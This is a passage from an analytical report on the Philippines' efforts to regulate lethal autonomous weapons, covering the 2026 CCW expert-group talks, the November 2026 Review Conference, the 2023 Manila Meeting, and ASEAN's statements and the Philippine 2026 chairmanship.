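The absence is surprising, because the statement called for negotiations within the CCW on a two-tier instrument, which is much of what the Philippines wanted. Wording may have been an obstacle, since the 42 states welcomed growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the Philippines prefers meaningful human control. But most of its partners had also proposed meaningful human control, and they signed. The Philippines did not reject the rolling text either, since the draft resolution it sponsored in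 New York the following month praised the text as a milestone.

Support for the text grew in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 76 states in favour of negotiating from it by 4 September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The total alone does not show whether the Philippines was among them.

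The Philippines seems to have been less prominent in the talks by then. Automated Decision Research counts 26 countries that spoke five or more times at the GGE's session in March 2026, and the Philippines is not among the 25 it names. According to Reaching Critical Will, Philippine delegates spoke seven times on 30 September 2021 alone. Other governments were now leading the push for a treaty, though the Philippines had not necessarily changed its position.

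In August 2026 the Philippines raised the subject under a different agreement, the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms. The Republic of the Philippines' *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026) suggests wording for the outcome document of the treaty's annual conference. The wording aims to strengthen risk assessment, transfer controls and measures to keep drones from reaching unauthorised users. It builds on the 2024 submission, which asked states to consider export controls on software that identifies targets autonomously for offensive weapons. Such controls could restrict who obtains autonomous weapons, but would not set how much control people must keep over them.

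The GGE's final session ended on 4 September 2026. The group adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of a meeting the following week. Even a strong report would not have been a treaty. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described the text under discussion in March as non-binding, though it could lead to negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the September report "heavily watered-down" and blamed Russia and the United States. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty.

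### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate was about to expire, so the CCW's members had to decide at their Review Conference in November what would follow. Seven states proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The Philippines was not among them. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

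The members weakened the plan over the last two days to try to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold reports that they first replaced the protocol with an "instrument" whose legal force they left open. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the members had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

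The final decision gives the experts until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, with no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" while conceding that one could see the glass as half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Neither ABC News nor Løvold reports what the Philippines said about the outcome.

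The decision keeps the work in the CCW, as the Philippines wanted, but does not secure the binding force or two-tier structure of Draft Protocol VI. It also misses the 2026 date Manalo had endorsed for a treaty. By the standard the Philippines set in Costa Rica, the decision is worthwhile only if it brings binding rules closer, and that depends heavily on Russia and the United States. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. If the Philippines did so, it could negotiate without Russia's consent, but it would have to give up the forum it called appropriate in 2024, and the resulting treaty would probably not bind the main military powers.

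## How has the Philippines raised autonomous weapons in Southeast Asia?

The Philippines' main regional effort was the Manila Meeting of 13 and 14 December 2023, to which it invited states from across the Indo-Pacific. It was not a meeting of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, of which the Philippines is a founding member. ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a statement on military AI in 2025, but it mentions neither autonomous weapons nor a treaty.

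### The Manila Meeting

In February 2020, the government's Office of the Special Envoy on Transnational Crime and the non-governmental organisation Nonviolence International Southeast Asia held the first Philippine national meeting on autonomous weapons. The meeting led to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the organisation's primer for government agencies, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots helped to fund. The organisation later worked with the Department of Foreign Affairs and the Department of National Defense on the Manila Meeting. The defence department's involvement is notable because a treaty would restrict its own forces.

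The Philippines planned to have its Indo-Pacific partners "craft rules" for autonomous weapons, according to BusinessMirror's *PHL lobbies UN for rules on devt use of killer robots* (2023). Assistant Secretary Maria Teresa Almojuela described a more modest official aim in the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH to Host First-Ever Regional Meet on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), saying that participants at the regional meeting would discuss the implications of using such weapons. On the meeting's website, the department noted that Costa Rica and Luxembourg had recently hosted regional conferences, and argued that the global debate should also include Indo-Pacific views.

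Counts of the participants vary. The department had expected 26 Indo-Pacific states and 6 observer states. On the opening day, its release *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023) reported "more than 30 countries", while BusinessWorld's *Philippines bats for rules on ethical use of autonomous weapon systems* reported 30. The best figures are probably in the department's release after the meeting, *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), which gives 24 Indo-Pacific states, 5 observer states and 16 international civil society organisations. Apart from the host, the department's releases name only Palau as a participating state, so they do not show how many ASEAN members came.

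Manalo opened the meeting by asking the delegates to be frank and to listen to one another. "The goal is not to speak in one voice," he said in his *Welcome Remarks*. This was realistic for a region that includes both India, which later abstained on Resolution 79/62, and Kiribati, which sponsored it. Manalo also gave his own government's view, presenting Draft Protocol VI as a workable route to a binding treaty by 2026. But he said that any such rules had to come from a process open to every region and to industry, armed forces and civil society.

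The First Committee had just approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked states to send their views to the Secretary-General. Manalo hoped the meeting would help each government prepare its submission. He closed by asking the delegates for their countries' support in the Philippines' campaign for a Security Council seat.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also addressed the meeting, according to UNODA's *We are facing unprecedented technological change, says High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* (2023). Three panels followed. The first covered the state of AI and how its use in weapons could change warfare, and the second covered compliance with international humanitarian law and the ethics of letting algorithms make decisions about human life. The third weighed the advantages and drawbacks of several possible responses, including Draft Protocol VI.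 Pupils from two science high schools in the Manila area also took part.

According to RNZ's *Palau makes stand against autonomous weapons revolution* (2023), Palau's vice president, J. Uduch Sengebau Senior, told the meeting that autonomous weapons endangered the marine life on which small island economies depend. This concern had received little attention elsewhere. She also wanted the debate to include climate change and said that security "requires more than just powerful weapons", but she acknowledged that the United States plays a crucial role in Palau's defence.

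Damage to the sea is a better reason to limit where autonomous weapons operate and for how long than to regulate autonomy in particular, since a torpedo harms a reef whether or not a person chose its target. Draft Protocol VI would require operators to be able to set those limits, though its backers proposed them to preserve human control, not to protect the environment. Stop Killer Robots' *Regional Briefing Paper*, a primer for Pacific island governments, collects the concerns they have voiced and aims to help them develop their positions. Those positions still differ. Fiji, for example, abstained on the resolution that Kiribati sponsored.

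### What came of the meeting

The Department of Foreign Affairs called the meeting a "turning point" in the region's discussion of AI, but the results it listed were more modest. Participants recommended more conversations in the region, and the Philippines intended to publish a report of their views. The department's account mentions no joint declaration, which is consistent with Manalo's remark about not speaking in one voice. The preamble of Resolution 79/62 mentions the meeting, but this commits none of the participants to a position.

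The Philippines held an event in Geneva on 4 March 2024, alongside that year's first GGE session. According to the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva's *Philippines elevates voices from Indo-Pacific on the issue of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Ambassador Carlos Sorreta called the Indo-Pacific a "region of high tension" where the use of force seemed to have a certain inevitability. He concluded that governments had to stay ahead of the threat and make progress on regulation. The panel included a Pakistani diplomat, a Swiss foreign ministry official and a director from Singapore's defence ministry. They discussed the effects of autonomous weapons on maritime security and the marine environment, so Palau's concern reached the diplomats working on the rules.

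Participants also said that someone needed to explain the issue to countries outside the CCW, and that this would take regional leadership. These countries pose a difficulty for the Philippine approach, because the protocol to the CCW that the Philippines wanted could not bind them unless they first joined the convention. A regional meeting can reach governments that the Geneva talks do not, but it cannot make them join the convention.

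The submissions to the Secretary-General are a rough test of whether the meeting achieved its practical aim. By 25 May 2024, the cut-off for the report, the United Nations had received replies from eleven Indo-Pacific states besides the Philippines: Australia, China, Fiji, India, Japan, Kiribati, New Zealand, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Sri Lanka. Some, such as India and Japan, would surely have replied without encouragement from Manila. Palau was not among the eleven. Singapore was the only other ASEAN member to reply in time, although the UN said it would post late submissions on its website.

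### Where the other ASEAN members stood

The Philippines was the only ASEAN member to sponsor Resolution 79/62, according to the United Nations list of original and later sponsors. No other ASEAN member voted against it or abstained in the General Assembly.

Singapore also engaged with the subject but was more cautious than the Philippines. It sent the Secretary-General its views, and one of its defence officials spoke at the Philippine event in Geneva. But unlike the Philippines, it abstained in committee on the paragraph that scheduled the New York consultations. It voted for the resolution as a whole, so its reservation was about the consultations rather than the subject.

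Sponsorship may also understate regional support for a treaty. All ASEAN members belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. But it is easy for a government to join such a widely shared position.

### The defence ministers' statement on AI

On 26 February 2025 in Penang, Malaysia, ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their joint statement on the use of AI across the defence sector (ASEAN, 2025). The ministers listed dangers that also appear in Resolution 79/62, including an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. However, they cited UN Resolution 79/239, on military AI in general, but not 79/62, which the General Assembly had adopted three weeks before 79/239.

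The statement comes closest to the Philippine position in its preamble, where the ministers recognised a need for safeguards, including some on "human judgement and control" when force is used. They did not say how much control people must keep, and they tied the safeguards to each state's "respective obligations" under international law without changing those obligations. The Philippines has asked for much more, including a ban on weapons designed to work outside meaningful human control.

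Only the first of the four commitments that follow mainly concerns restraint. In it, the ministers promised to promote responsible use of AI and to ensure that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". This fits the Philippine demand that someone always be answerable for what a weapon does. The other three commitments are largely about building capacity. The ministers agreed to share knowledge, narrow the gaps in AI between ASEAN members, carry out joint research and bring AI into the work of their expert groups.

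The Philippines joined the statement as an ASEAN member, but the text does not attribute any wording to individual governments. Joining it does not contradict Philippine policy, since a government can want its forces to use AI and also want a ban on weapons that nobody controls. The Philippines accepts military AI for navigation and precision guidance, and Manalo told the Manila Meeting that developing countries should have equitable access to the technology.

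The ministers also noted that ASEAN's defence establishments were already incorporating AI into military applications. These applications are not necessarily autonomous weapons. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot selects each target, even if AI helps keep it on course. If the drone's software proposed targets for the pilot to approve, the treaty the Philippines wants might regulate the drone without necessarily banning it.

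Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said in October 2025 that the ministers' next meetings would adopt a joint statement on cooperation on AI in defence, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). The statement's title closely resembles that of the Penang text, so he may have meant a version of that text for ASEAN and its outside partners. He described its purpose as a commitment to "approach AI responsibly", which is also much weaker than a treaty.

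### The 2026 chairmanship

The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, the year by which Manalo had wanted a treaty, and so had a say over the agenda. President Marcos, who in 2022 had called for rules against the weaponisation of AI, presided over the leaders' summit in Cebu on 8 May. The part of the summit statement on political and security cooperation mentions neither autonomous weapons nor military AI (ASEAN, 2026). The leaders discussed AI as an economic priority, chiefly as a tool for small businesses and health services.

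The same part of the leaders' statement covers other disarmament issues. It discusses at length the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, as well as the clearance of mines and other explosive remnants of war. ASEAN had sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the nuclear treaty as a group, and the leaders welcomed its adoption on 1 December 2025. They did not mention there the Assembly's third resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Philippines had sponsored and the Assembly adopted the same day.

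ASEAN can evidently act together on weapons when its members agree. The nuclear treaty is also a precedent for binding rules without the strongest military powers, since the leaders were still trying to persuade nuclear-weapon states to sign its protocol. But ASEAN works by consensus, so its summit statements contain only what every member will accept. The chair can propose a subject and fail to get it into the text, so the Philippines may have raised autonomous weapons even though the security section does not mention them.

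Another opportunity came in October, when the defence ministers met in Cebu. On 28 October ASEAN's own ministers adopted two documents, one marking 50 years of the region's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation and the other marking 20 years of their meetings. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) reports that the documents reaffirmed shared principles and regional cooperation. The next day the ministers met eight partner countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States. Gilberto Teodoro Jr., the Philippine defence secretary, opened that session with three priorities: respect for international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security. In Angeles's account, Teodoro did not raise autonomous weapons, although the CCW's Review Conference was only weeks away and Russia and the United States most needed persuading.

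Defence ministers do not negotiate arms treaties, and Philippine diplomats may have thought Geneva the better place to press the case. But the defence department was already familiar with the subject, having helped to organise the Manila Meeting three years earlier. Singapore took over as chair of the defence ministers' meetings when the session closed on 29 October, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026).
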